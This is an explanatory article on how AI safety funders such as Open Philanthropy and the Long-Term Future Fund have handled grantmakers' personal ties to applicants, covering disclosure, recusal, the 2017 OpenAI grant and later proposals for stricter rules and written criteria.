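# Conflicts of interest among grantmakers in AI safety funding

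## How AI safety funders came to fund people they knew, up to 2017

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. AI companies pay for some of this work, and a handful of philanthropic funders pay for much of the rest. The people who decide on the funders' grants are often friends, housemates, colleagues or former mentors of the applicants. Many on both sides belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Since 2016 the funders have tried several ways of handling these ties. Critics disagree with the funders, and with each other, about whether having a grantmaker step aside removes bias from a decision or just leaves it less informed.

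### The funders

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, though Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that other donors gave over $200 million across all causes that year. A staff member called the grant investigator examines a possible grant and recommends it. In 2026 a typical grant needed active approval from only one other person, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The same update reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 and that its largest single AI safety grant was $160 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, used a slightly different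 definition and counted 226 public grants in 2025 worth about $400 million, an average of about $1.8 million each.

The Long-Term Future Fund made far smaller grants, averaging about $43,000. It was part of EA Funds, which started in 2017 and distributes money from many donors. A committee of mostly part-time fund managers chose the grants. According to EA Funds, the fund had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million by August 2026, when the managers announced its closure.

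Open Philanthropy had few rivals in the years up to 2017, so its habits mattered more. Neither the Survival and Flourishing Fund nor Manifund existed yet. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. It uses a method called the S-Process, in which evaluators rank projects, funders choose which evaluators to follow, and software divides the money. The fund made 89 grants in 2025, worth about $35 million. Manifund, a platform that gives budgets to individual regrantors, has run AI safety programmes since 2023.

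### Why grantmakers and applicants know each other

The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, and it was almost certainly smaller still in 2017. By the bulletin's counts, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund together made 549 AI safety grants in 2025, about one for every two full-time workers. A grantmaker who stays for a few years will meet a large share of the possible applicants.

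Many of them also live near one another. In *Fundraising for Mox*, the founder of a San Francisco workspace wondered why all the AI safety hubs were across the bay in Berkeley. Constellation, one of those hubs, treats mingling as one of its purposes. Its job advertisement *Site Operations Lead* explains that a workspace open all year gives relationships and trust time to develop. Asterisk's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* describes how high rents and large Victorian houses encourage group living in the Bay Area. People who meet through work can therefore easily end up sharing a home.

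People also move between jobs giving money and jobs receiving it. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a move to the AI company after almost seven years at the funder. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critical essay, traces the career of an evaluation group's co-founder through OpenAI, a university research centre and a philanthropic adviser, and calls the pattern a revolving door. The Long-Term Future Fund had this overlap by design. Its departing head wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it had relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded, because full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of their own.

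Open Philanthropy also hired for connections. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, a 2016 account of how the organisation chose grants, Helen Toner wrote that in established fields it looked for programme officers who already had networks there. So staff often had ties to people in their field before they joined.

### Conflicts of interest and their remedies

A conflict of interest is a personal, professional or financial tie that could bias a grant decision, or could reasonably seem to. Foundations normally include perceived conflicts in their definitions. Margaret A. Cargill Philanthropies' *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers potential, actual and perceived conflicts, and Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* includes perceived clashes between private interests and official duties.

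Conflicts of interest can do two kinds of harm. Bias can send money to a weaker project because a grantmaker likes the applicant, leaving a stranger's better project unfunded. Donors and rejected applicants can also lose trust, even when the decision was sound, because they have no way to check it. Bak-Coleman quotes a test that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies to its own staff: if it published the full details of a conflict, would a reasonable outsider have materially less trust in the assessment?

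The mildest remedy is internal disclosure, which means telling colleagues or a manager at the funder about the conflict. They can then discount an enthusiastic recommendation, if they know enough to judge by how much. Outsiders don't benefit directly. Public disclosure means stating the conflict in the published account of the grant. It mainly affects trust, because outsiders can judge for themselves, and it may also make a grantmaker more careful beforehand. It does not change who decides, and it reduces the privacy of the people named.

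In an independent review, someone without the tie assesses the project again. This addresses bias directly, but only if a competent reviewer exists, which isn't guaranteed in a field of a few hundred people. Recusal means stepping aside from the decision. Funders differ on whether a recused person may still give information or advice. This matters a great deal, because if an expert can't contribute, the funder loses their knowledge as well as their vote. Refusing the grant deals with both harms but also loses the project.

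### The case for tolerating conflicts

In *Hits-based giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, explained why it tolerated close ties. He began with expected value, the size of each outcome multiplied by its probability. A $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky suspected that the best philanthropy looks like the second grant, with a few enormous successes making up for many failures. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

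Karnofsky argued that if a few projects account for most of the good a funder does, missing one is a serious loss. He expected those projects to often rest on ideas that most people reject, so the people best able to recognise them would be the few who already share the funder's outlook, and such people tend to become friends. He used himself as an example. He lived with people who shared his interest in effective giving, and a conflict-of-interest rule barring his friends from advising him or seeking funding would have shut out some of the opinions he valued most.

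In the essay, Karnofsky acknowledged that Open Philanthropy faced "a greatly elevated risk that we aren't being objective" when the case for a grant was hard to separate from the relationships around it. He granted that this would be a major problem for a funder looking for the best-evidenced projects. To guard against it, he wrote, staff should disclose relevant connections to decision-makers, seek out opposing views and the best counter-arguments, understand the main issues themselves where practical, ask how their relationships might be distorting their judgement, and get input from colleagues without such ties. Even with these safeguards, he expected to recommend some grants that many friends supported and few outsiders found interesting.

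The argument is a good objection to the rule it was made against, which would stop friends from giving advice or applying for grants. It is a much weaker objection to recusing the grantmaker, because Karnofsky could have heard everything a friend knew and then left the decision to someone else. None of the five safeguards requires a grantmaker to do this.

The essay also does not mention that money for a friend's project is money that another project does not get, and the other project might have been the great success. The funder would not discover this mistake quickly from results, because a funder that expects most of its grants to fail can learn very little about its own bias from failures. If each grant has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, ten grants in a row will all fail about 35% of the time even without favouritism.

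Open Philanthropy's approval process put further weight on individual judgement. Toner described a process in which a grant investigator took a proposal through several rounds of questions and then needed sign-off from senior staff, with as few decision-makers as possible. A March 2017 update added a formal rule that senior staff had to agree with the case for at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking. For up to 40%, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more, and up to 10% could go ahead at the officer's discretion after basic checks. This is a sensible way to use expertise, but it leaves fewer colleagues able to notice when an expert is being too kind to a friend.

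### The OpenAI grant

In the same month, Open Philanthropy announced a grant that raised nearly all these issues. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million in general support, $10 million a year for three years, for OpenAI, a research laboratory founded in 2015 that was then a nonprofit. This was far more than it had given anyone else working on risks from AI. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and relatively little from the money.

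The grant page ends with a section disclosing relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were employed as researchers at OpenAI, the grantee, and were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who headed Open Philanthropy and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

Elsewhere on the page, Open Philanthropy counts the ties in the grant's favour. It expected the existing informal relationships, and both organisations' being in San Francisco, to help them communicate. It ranked OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted what it wanted, which was industrial laboratories that had top researchers and were working explicitly towards transformative AI. It based that ranking in large part on the advisers' views, and it also consulted the advisers during the investigation. It did not say which advisers gave which views, so a reader cannot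 tell how much of the case for funding OpenAI came from OpenAI's own staff.

It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. The grant page does not name the grant investigator. According to *Hits-based giving*, both Tuna and Karnofsky had to approve grant recommendations, and nothing on the grant page suggests that Karnofsky or the two advisers stepped aside. Critics have inferred that none of them did, which is reasonable, but the page would look the same if someone had stepped aside without anyone recording it. Some of these critics take no view on whether the grant was improper. They argue that a funder should avoid the appearance of impropriety so that outsiders need not work out case by case how suspicious to be.

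The board seat added another conflict. As a director, Karnofsky owed loyalty to OpenAI, but he also ran Open Philanthropy, which would consider renewing the grant after three years. A key question for that review was whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping OpenAI become a force for safety, and answering it largely meant judging Karnofsky's own work.

Defenders have mostly argued about consequences. In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant who had reread correspondence from 2016 and talked with Karnofsky wrote that Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leadership to spend time on safety and governance. The same participant was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, and thought it would probably have raised its next round sooner or received more from its other backers. Another participant replied that frontier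 research is partly luck, and that $30 million buys more attempts at a breakthrough. Neither point settles whether the decision was biased, because a grant's results don't show whether it was made impartially.

### The end of routine public disclosure

Readers know about the ties behind the OpenAI grant only because Open Philanthropy published them. In August 2017 it stopped publishing most relationship disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website. It revised *Hits-based giving* to reflect the change. It had already stopped publishing detailed write-ups by default in September 2016, according to a note on its *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant*.

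Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* still required grant investigators to report potentially relevant relationships internally during the approval process, and to lean towards openness when unsure. Decision-makers considered those relationships before approving a grant. The policy does not require recusal. Open Philanthropy kept a few public disclosures where people had already discussed the relationship elsewhere or where it was important to the basic case for a grant. It also kept the disclosure on the OpenAI page.

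Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the change: its thinking had changed about what information was important to share, and some disclosures seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. Privacy is a good reason not to disclose romantic and family ties. A grantee may never have agreed to appear in a funder's public record as somebody's partner, and the people who approve the grant can weigh the tie without publishing it. Privacy is a much weaker reason not to disclose professional ties, such as an adviser's job at the organisation receiving the money, yet the change covered relationships of every kind. Open Philanthropy could also have published that a conflict existed and how it was handled, without names or details.

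The objection is that readers could no longer treat a missing disclosure as some evidence that there was no tie. After August 2017, when Open Philanthropy stopped disclosing ties routinely, there might be no tie, or a close one that colleagues had discussed and accepted. One critic wrote that they had to assume a significant chance that any given decision was unfairly biased, and that they trusted the organisation's work less as a result. The critic granted that Open Philanthropy mainly advised a very small number of donors, who could presumably ask to see what the public could not. Small donors, rejected applicants and other researchers had no such access. The few disclosures still online can also mislead them, by making the OpenAI grant look more exceptional than it may have been.

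## The Long-Term Future Fund's rules, 2019 to 2021: from publishing conflicts to stepping aside

Two years after Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most of its staff's ties to grantees, the Long-Term Future Fund still published its own. It had a greater need to do so than Open Philanthropy, because its many donors could judge its grants only from what it told them.

### The informal practice of 2019

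In 2019 the fund had no detailed written policy on personal ties. Its managers each entered a vote and a suggested amount for every application in a spreadsheet. They then chose grants through a mix of independent voting and discussion, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), and any manager could veto any grant. A manager with a possible conflict described it in a comment on the applicant's row, and a colleague who suspected one could do the same. The other managers then decided whether the manager with the possible conflict should withdraw from voting.

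The fund's managers went by custom in deciding which ties mattered. They expected an applicant's current or former partner to withdraw. An old friendship or past work together usually meant only a note to colleagues and a mention in the published write-up. If a manager shared a home with the applicant, the fund hesitated to rely on that manager's opinion alone and usually sought outside feedback. When a conflicted manager's vote had affected the outcome, the write-up described the conflict, and sometimes a manager less closely tied to the applicant added a second assessment.

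The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) grant report describes a round of 13 grants worth $415,697 in total. One manager wrote up four of them and added a note on a potential conflict of interest to three. The recipient of a $23,000 grant was living with the manager at the time and helping with odd jobs. The head of a software company that received $10,000 was a friend and former housemate, and the recipient of $20,000 had been a friend since university. A second manager added an assessment of the $23,000 grant to compensate, but also knew the applicant. Elsewhere in the report, a manager gives past dealings with an applicant in an earlier job as a reason for thinking well of them, and does not call this a conflict.

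Donors could use these notes to discount a friend's praise. The internal check is harder to assess because, by the fund's own account, colleagues had so far always agreed with the conflicted manager about whether to withdraw. The managers may have judged their own cases well, or nobody may have wanted to overrule a colleague. The veto was a further safeguard, but only if another manager knew enough about the project to object.

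### The draft of February 2020

On 5 February 2020 Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, posted a draft conflict-of-interest policy in *Request for Feedback* and invited criticism (Habryka 2020). He had written it with the other managers and staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which then housed EA Funds. Because he expected a significant share of grants to go to people the managers already knew, the draft rarely required managers to recuse themselves, which meant not voting, and instead asked them to be very open about their conflicts.

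| Tie between manager and applicant | Can the manager vote? | Does the fund publish the tie if it makes the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Partner, now or within the past year | No | Not generally |
| Close family | No | Not generally |
| Substantial relationship that ended over a year ago, or a partner's other partner | Yes | Yes |
| Housemate | Yes | Yes |
| Manager's partner or very close friend works for the applicant or depends on them | Yes | Yes |
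| Close friend (about four hours a month together over the past year) | Yes | Yes |
| Joint project with at least $10,000 at stake or over 50 hours of work | Yes | Yes |
| Manager is assessing the applicant for an unrelated job or grant | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary friend | Yes | No |

For close friends, joint projects and unrelated assessments, the draft called for "disclosure" but did not specify to whom. Habryka replied that he planned to disclose close friendships for a while and let donors tell the fund whether any grants looked bad as a result.

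The draft also listed non-binding factors that should make a manager more inclined to disclose a tie. They included an applicant in dire financial need, a past feud, a rival project, a major favour, and an intense shared experience such as a week-long retreat.

Under these rules the public would not normally learn of the closest ties, because those led to recusal and the fund kept recusals private. It also would not learn of hostile ties, because a manager with a grudge does harm by getting someone rejected, and the fund did not publish rejections. Habryka conceded that this left many decisions without accountability. One commenter suggested giving rejected applicants a short write-up that included any conflicts, which they could share if they wished.

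CEA was drafting a separate and stricter rule about a manager's own organisation. This covered any organisation that the manager worked or volunteered for, had worked for in the past 12 months, expected to join, helped to govern, or had a substantial financial interest in. It also covered any organisation that employed the manager's partner or a close relative. The manager could not propose, argue for or vote for a grant to it, but could oppose one and could give colleagues relevant information neutrally. EA Funds had already applied a similar restriction at a sister fund. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019) announced a new manager who worked for a potential grantee and would not propose, advocate or approve grants to it.

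CEA's rule distinguished between giving information and arguing for a grant. The draft on personal ties did not, so a fund manager who lived with an applicant could give information, argue for the grant and vote on it. The two texts also clashed when a manager's partner worked for the applicant. CEA required the manager to recuse themselves, while the draft only required them to publish the conflict. The draft supplemented CEA's policy, so the stricter rule presumably applied.

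### The argument over recusal

Several commenters found the draft too lax. One thought it fairly obvious that a close friendship or an active collaboration should require recusal, and that even ordinary friendship should require disclosure. Another could not imagine voting objectively on a housemate or close friend, especially one who badly needed the money. A defender of the draft replied that chief executives regularly make decisions about people they are close to, and many do it well. I find the comparison weak, because a chief executive who keeps a poor manager on usually sees the results and is harmed by them, while a grantmaker who favours a friend is spending donors' money and may never see the results.

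Habryka's main defence was that, for most applications, only one or two managers knew enough to judge the project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The managers were all part-time and could not realistically spend more than an hour together on each grant, which was too short for one of them to pass on everything they knew. If the expert stepped aside, the others would have to reject the application or take the expert's word for it. In the second case, their votes would look like independent judgements but mostly reflect trust in a conflicted colleague. He preferred to let the expert vote, collect more references, and rely on colleagues to veto a grant that seemed to result from a conflict. He also cited Open Philanthropy as a precedent for being slow to recuse.

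A critic responded that Habryka had a very weak form of recusal in mind. A US Supreme Court justice who steps aside takes no part in the debate or the vote. The critic wrote that the policy would have achieved nothing if a conflicted manager's word still decided the outcome, so the other managers should research the application themselves. This would deal with the bias, but it would take time that the managers said they didn't have.

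In May 2020 Jonas Vollmer, who was executive director of EA Funds by 2021, asked what the fund would lose by recusing managers with conflicts. A recused manager could still provide information, he argued, and the others could still vote for the grant. They would also have to investigate it more carefully, which Habryka wanted. Vollmer thought a veto was less reliable than recusal because it depended on colleagues paying attention.

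Habryka answered that, in his experience, recused people stop arguing for a grant, and without another expert the grant is usually rejected. He added that heavy use of recusal would penalise managers for getting to know promising projects. He accepted that recused staff might pass on their knowledge in an organisation where colleagues could spend hundreds of hours talking to each other, but he did not expect this to happen in a loosely connected committee.

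He gave no cases or figures for the claim that recused people fall silent. If they do, the fund could ask them for a written briefing. Lack of time is a better argument, though the shortage was partly a choice about budgets. One commenter said they would rather the fund put more resources into its decisions so that it could adopt stricter rules. EA Funds later moved somewhat in that direction. In March 2021, *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas_ and SamDeere, 2021) announced new managers and a trial of guest managers, and managers could now be paid $40 an hour for what had been volunteer work. But the funds were also receiving record numbers of applications, so it isn't clear that each application got more attention.

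### An invented vote

Suppose five managers score an application, which needs an average of 2.5 to pass. The applicant's housemate gives it 5 and the other four each give it 2, so it passes with 2.6. If the housemate steps aside and stays silent, the average is 2.0 and the application fails. If the housemate steps aside but explains the project to the others, and they each raise their score by 1, it passes with 3.0. These numbers are made up, and the fund did not decide purely by averages.

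A critic of the draft would point out that one housemate's vote was enough to fund a project that four colleagues had scored below the bar. Habryka could answer that the four might have scored it low out of ignorance, in which case recusal would have made the fund miss a good grant. Who is right depends on what the housemate knows, and the scores don't measure that.

The 3.0 supports Vollmer, since the housemate's knowledge informed the decision even though the housemate didn't vote. But the four managers might have raised their scores simply because they trusted the housemate. In that case the result would be the same, and the housemate would have had more influence by stepping aside than by voting.

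If the housemate both explains the project and votes, the average is 3.4, and the application passes, as it did at 3.0. So if the explanation works, the vote doesn't change the outcome. The vote matters when colleagues have heard the case and still score the project too low to pass, which is when a friend's vote is hardest to defend. It also matters when there was no time to explain. I think this is a good argument for letting a recused manager inform the others, as long as the committee makes time to listen.

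Each vote counts for more on a smaller committee. In March 2021 the fund had three permanent managers and three guests. If only the permanent managers had voted, scores of 5, 2 and 2 would have averaged 3.0, and one manager's recusal would have left two people to decide.

### Privacy, boards and records

Other commenters objected to publishing so much. One doubted that the fund should ever make past relationships public, because doing so could damage reputations and put people off applying, and some might feel pressured into revealing private matters to get a grant. Under the draft's suggested threshold, a relationship of more than two weeks could count. Another commenter warned that with precise thresholds, a manager who did not report a friendship would be signalling that it wasn't a close one.

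Habryka defended being specific. He wrote that romantic relationships were involved in more than half of the abuses of power he had seen arise from conflicts of interest, and that vague policies had done basically nothing about them. He offered the details only in private, so readers could not check this. He added that grantees would see a write-up before publication and could ask for changes, or for a new vote without the manager concerned. That protects privacy, but a grantee who needed that manager's vote would risk the grant by asking.

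Habryka had suggested a small external board, made up of CEA staff by default, to rule on difficult cases. The commenter who was worried about past relationships liked this idea because a board could privately insist on recusal or decide that a relationship was harmless. Habryka came to lean against it, fearing that a board would have even less time than the managers and that adding boards spreads responsibility until nobody really has any. Another commenter thought a board could prevent huge errors while spending very little time.

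A lighter proposal was to have managers tell a third party within the organisation about any tie that a reasonable person might think had influenced them. The third party would choose between recusal, publication, a second opinion and no action, and would keep a private record in case anyone raised concerns later. The commenter who suggested it expected one email exchange to be enough and noted that the Australian Public Service uses a similar system. I think it was the best of the proposals, because it would have stopped managers from effectively ruling on their own cases, with little loss of time or privacy. Donors would still have had to trust that the third party was independent, which is hard to guarantee in such a small field.

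### The internal EA Funds policy

EA Funds eventually chose recusal over publishing conflicts. A conflict-of-interest policy was in use by March 2021, when some members of the committee appointing fund managers recused themselves under it, according to Jonas_ and SamDeere. Vollmer hoped then to publish the policy within weeks, but posted it on 13 January 2022, after a reader asked again, and called it a beta version. The 2021 wording may have been different.

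Potential conflicts under the policy include romantic relationships, close friendships, close working relationships and living together. Managers tell the fund's chair that they have a conflict but need not specify what kind. By default, they then don't discuss the grant or vote on it, and they give up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues can speak freely. If the conflict involves a partner or best friend, colleagues also vote in that document, where the conflicted manager can't see the votes. Colleagues can still ask the manager for information or an opinion, and the manager can offer it, much as an outside referee would. This is essentially what Vollmer had proposed in 2020.

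Managers do not have to publish either the conflict or the recusal. Penalties for breaking the rules range from advice to be more careful up to removal from the fund and the return of the grant money.

The rules allowed an exception when recusal would leave the fund unable to evaluate a grant. EA Funds would first try to pass the application to another good grantmaker. If that was difficult, it preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict of interest to no evaluation or a significantly worse one, after the fund's chair and the executive director had carefully discussed the case.

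The policy gives the example of an applicant for technical AI safety funding who lives with the only person who knows the research area. Other grantmakers in the area are too busy or, in the fund's view, lack good judgement. EA Funds would discuss the conflict, perhaps involve the executive director or trustees, and might still make the grant.

In 2019 the housemate would have flagged the tie in the spreadsheet and probably voted. The fund would usually have sought outside feedback, and it would have published the tie if the vote had mattered. Under the 2020 draft the housemate could have voted, and the fund would have published the tie unless the housemate chose to step aside. Under the later policy the housemate would normally step aside, but in this example the fund might still rely on the housemate's judgement, and it would not have to tell donors about the tie.

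The exception covers the situation Habryka had described as common, in which the person who understands a project also knows the applicant. If he was right, the fund might often have needed the exception. The fund also had a lot of discretion in applying it, because the test depended partly on the fund's opinion of other grantmakers' judgement. The critics of 2020 had won stricter voting rules, but the fund no longer had to publish conflicts or recusals, so donors could not tell how often it needed the exception or whether it followed the rules.

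Later accounts suggest that the fund applied the policy flexibly. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (Linch, 2022) describes how Linch, a guest manager on the fund, at first stepped aside over even small conflicts, but later would do so definitely for romantic relationships, very likely for housing or employment ties, and probably for close friends. Vollmer's successor thought this was consistent with the policy, and added that EA Funds often advised managers with a conflict to proceed as usual or to join the discussion without voting, although the written default was to stay out of both the discussion and the vote. EA Funds still intended to publish a polished version of the policy but had no date for it.

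## Criticism of recusal and calls for stricter rules, 2023 to 2025

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaking programme that had also supported AI safety. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Applicants became even more dependent on Open Philanthropy, and members of the movement looked more closely at the links between its funding and personal friendships. Much of the argument took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. According to one critic's post there, Moskovitz remarked that the forum functioned as a conflict-of-interest appeals board for Open Philanthropy.

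In 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers and critics argued about whether a manager with a conflict of interest should vote. The critics of 2023 objected that even if every such manager stepped aside, the colleagues who decide instead may have the same friends, housemates and views.

### Shared networks

One forum critic thought that having each grantmaker report their own ties might not be enough if the grantmakers were close friends, because they would treat a colleague's partner or housemate differently from a stranger.

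Another critic had turned down a part-time grantmaking job partly because of these dynamics. The critic described a Berkeley social scene in which grantmakers saw few people outside effective altruism and anyone might one day apply to Open Philanthropy. Grantmakers had also sometimes asked the critic's opinion of applicants. Such informal references favour friends of friends, and recusal rules rarely cover them because the person giving the opinion has no formal part in the decision.

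Shared views have a similar effect. A critique written after the FTX collapse argued that a small group of people with similar backgrounds had set the movement's priorities, and that applicants limited their ideas to what a narrow range of grantmakers would like. If a grantmaker steps aside from a friend's application, a colleague with the same outlook may approve it for the same reasons.

The critics had little evidence about particular grants. One post listed well-funded AI alignment organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area and concluded that close connections to Open Philanthropy's staff seemed almost necessary for funding. A reader pointed out that the list left out some organisations with large grants. Another replied that people who care about AI safety move to Berkeley because their colleagues are there, and then get to know the grantmakers. If so, being established in the field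 could explain both the friendships and the grants, and the pattern alone would be weak evidence of favouritism.

A defender of the funders compared them with the US Supreme Court, asking whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a good friend of Antonin Scalia, should have recused herself from every case in which he had a conflict. A critic answered that judges have much more experience in their profession and must justify their decisions against constitutional and case law. The second point is a good one because anyone can read a judgment and look for signs of favouritism, whereas Open Philanthropy no longer published detailed write-ups by default.

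### Proposals for stricter rules

The mildest proposal was that grant reviewers should always recuse themselves from their housemates' applications. One reader guessed that this already happened, and another doubted it, citing the Long-Term Future Fund and the 2017 OpenAI grant. EA Funds' policy already made recusal the default in such cases, but neither reader knew what the rules were or whether anyone followed them.

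A stricter proposal was to make no grants where someone at the funder was romantically involved with someone at the grantee. Jeff Kaufman, a forum contributor whose employer had received Open Philanthropy funding, replied that this was unworkable. Open Philanthropy had about 80 staff, and he estimated that the organisations it regularly dealt with had around 10,000 people, which makes 800,000 possible pairs. A grantee would have to ask job candidates whether they were involved with any of the 80, and if so, weigh hiring them against losing most of its funding. Kaufman wrote that recusal at the funder was the standard remedy outside effective altruism and seemed reasonable inside it too.

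He thought a narrower ban would make more sense, though he was not sure it was a good idea. It would cover only the grantee's top executives and the funder's staff in the relevant area, including their supervisors. The person who had proposed the full ban accepted the point about scale but still worried that loyalty would make it hard for colleagues to vote against somebody's partner.

Kaufman's numbers are a strong argument against the full ban. His appeal to normal practice is weaker, because recusal works best when the remaining decision-makers don't know the applicant, and the critics complained that in AI safety they often do. A narrower ban would avoid that problem, but it would also make funders reject good projects because of someone's private life and give couples a reason to hide their relationship.

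Much also depends on which ties count as conflicts. One commenter said it would be sketchy for an investigator to share a two-person flat with an applicant and never tell the funder, but saw no problem if a funder's accountant had a fiancée whose other partner was also the partner of someone running a grantee. Critics and defenders could probably have agreed on both cases. They disagreed about whether a grantmaker who reports a tie and steps aside has done enough, because that depends on the colleagues who then make the decision.

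Other critics wanted grantmakers from outside the network. In a 2025 series of posts on AI governance funding, the head of an advocacy group presented a census of the grantmaking staff at five large AI safety funders and reported that essentially none of them had grantmaking experience at a mainstream foundation. The author urged large funders to keep advertising until they had hired at least ten people with such experience, along with ten experienced political advocates. In another discussion, a commenter asked whether experienced grantmakers from elsewhere could assess budgets, management and performance targets while part-time advisers supplied the technical knowledge. The person making the decision would then not know the applicant, though the advisers still might.

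In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) roughly estimated that only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years, had regularly seen promising proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. An independent review of one grant therefore takes time from other applicants. But the shortage is also a reason to recruit grantmakers from outside the network, since they would add capacity and have fewer ties to the network.

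### The case for written criteria

The 2025 series also argued that AI safety funders judged most governance applications without formal criteria. Its author had a stake in the matter, because the main funders had declined to support the advocacy group, which had run out of money. The author sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders and wrote that none of their corrections changed the main point.

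Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy thinking in its rejection email, which the author published, but doubted the group's political skills and gave no scores or benchmarks. It did publish considerations for AI governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but it assessed them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored applications from -5 to +5 and compared the average with a threshold, but had no written explanation of what earned a point.

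The author contrasted this with a process they had helped run for homelessness services in the western United States. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges rated whatever the organisers could not count, and the organisers averaged those ratings and published the final scores.

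A system like this makes favouritism harder. A grantmaker who likes an applicant can raise a single overall score from 2 to 4 without saying anything false, and perhaps without noticing. Under written criteria, they would have to credit the applicant with apartments that don't exist, or give a mark for management well above everyone else's, which a colleague could question. Writing the criteria before applications arrive also stops a grantmaker from choosing standards to suit a friend.

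Scoring systems do less to address shared views among grantmakers. A committee that prefers research to advocacy can build that preference into the points and then apply it consistently, though outsiders could at least see the points and object.

The author estimated the cost at about $600,000 a year for Open Philanthropy, or a twentieth of a typical administrative budget for $100 million of AI governance grants. That would pay for a couple of full-time staff. One grantmaker worried that applicants would pursue points instead of the purpose behind them. If a funder rewarded meetings with members of Congress, for example, advocates might arrange hundreds of useless ones with junior staff. The author proposed scoring the quality of meetings as well, and letting funders override the total if they explained why in writing. Friendship could still influence an override, but colleagues could examine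 the written explanation.

The harder problem is that, by the author's own account, AI governance funders get almost no feedback on which grants reduce the risk of catastrophe, and it is unclear what success would even mean for a research paper. Homelessness programmes, by contrast, produce results that people can count within a year. An AI governance funder can count papers and meetings without knowing whether they matter. Criteria would also tend to penalise the odd, unpopular projects that Karnofsky's hits-based giving was meant to find. They are probably most useful for the ordinary parts of an application, such as the budget, the team's record and whether it did what it promised last time.

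### Published policies and a guide for grantmakers

Kaufman also called on effective altruist organisations to publish their conflict-of-interest policies, as the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations do. People worried about a particular case could then check which rules should have applied, and other organisations could borrow the wording. He wrote to organisations that had no public policy, and in response Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found charities, reviewed and published its policy. Publishing a policy is easy, but it helps outsiders check a funder's conduct only when they already know that a tie exists.

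Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote *COI policies for grantmakers* (2023), a guide for funders drafting conflict-of-interest policies. She argued that ordinary workplace rules, which deal with matters like giving a contract to a brother's company, don't prepare people for a social circle that sees them as a source of money. Her proposed rules would cover part-time and volunteer grantmakers and regrantors. She suggested they might also cover people whom grantmakers regularly ask about applicants. This would address the informal references that recusal doesn't cover.

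Wise suggested that funders could rate conflicts by severity, treating ties to housemates and co-workers as moderate and ties to close family and current partners as high. She thought friends and housemates should disclose the tie but need not recuse themselves, a milder rule than EA Funds' written default. A grantmaker unsure about a relationship could discuss it privately with someone at the funder in a role like human resources. Someone with a conflict could share information and opinions without taking part in the final vote. Her list of ties to consider also included debts, rival projects, long-running internet arguments and any case where it would feel awkward to say no.

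The guide also covered what happens after a grant, which the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 draft had largely left out. It said grantmakers should not date or ask out people they have funded, except perhaps after time has passed and someone has changed roles. If a conflict develops anyway, the funder should tell the grantee that somebody else will decide on future applications. Wise wanted to make sure that nobody entered or stayed in a relationship because of its effect on their funding, and recusal does not achieve this if the grantee doesn't know about it.

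### The separation of EA Funds from Open Philanthropy

Some critics were more concerned about ties between institutions. *Bad omens in current EA governance* called for funds to disclose their conflicts and for the break-up of the Effective Ventures Foundation, the parent charity of both EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism. The post at first accused one project of not stating a conflict anywhere, but its author later added that they had missed the statement.

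In August 2023 EA Funds announced that it would separate from Open Philanthropy. The chairs of two of its funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, also worked at Open Philanthropy. Their supervisor at Open Philanthropy sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and regularly advised the head of EA Funds. Over the previous year Open Philanthropy had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs and a substantial share of the two funds' budgets, although most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from others.

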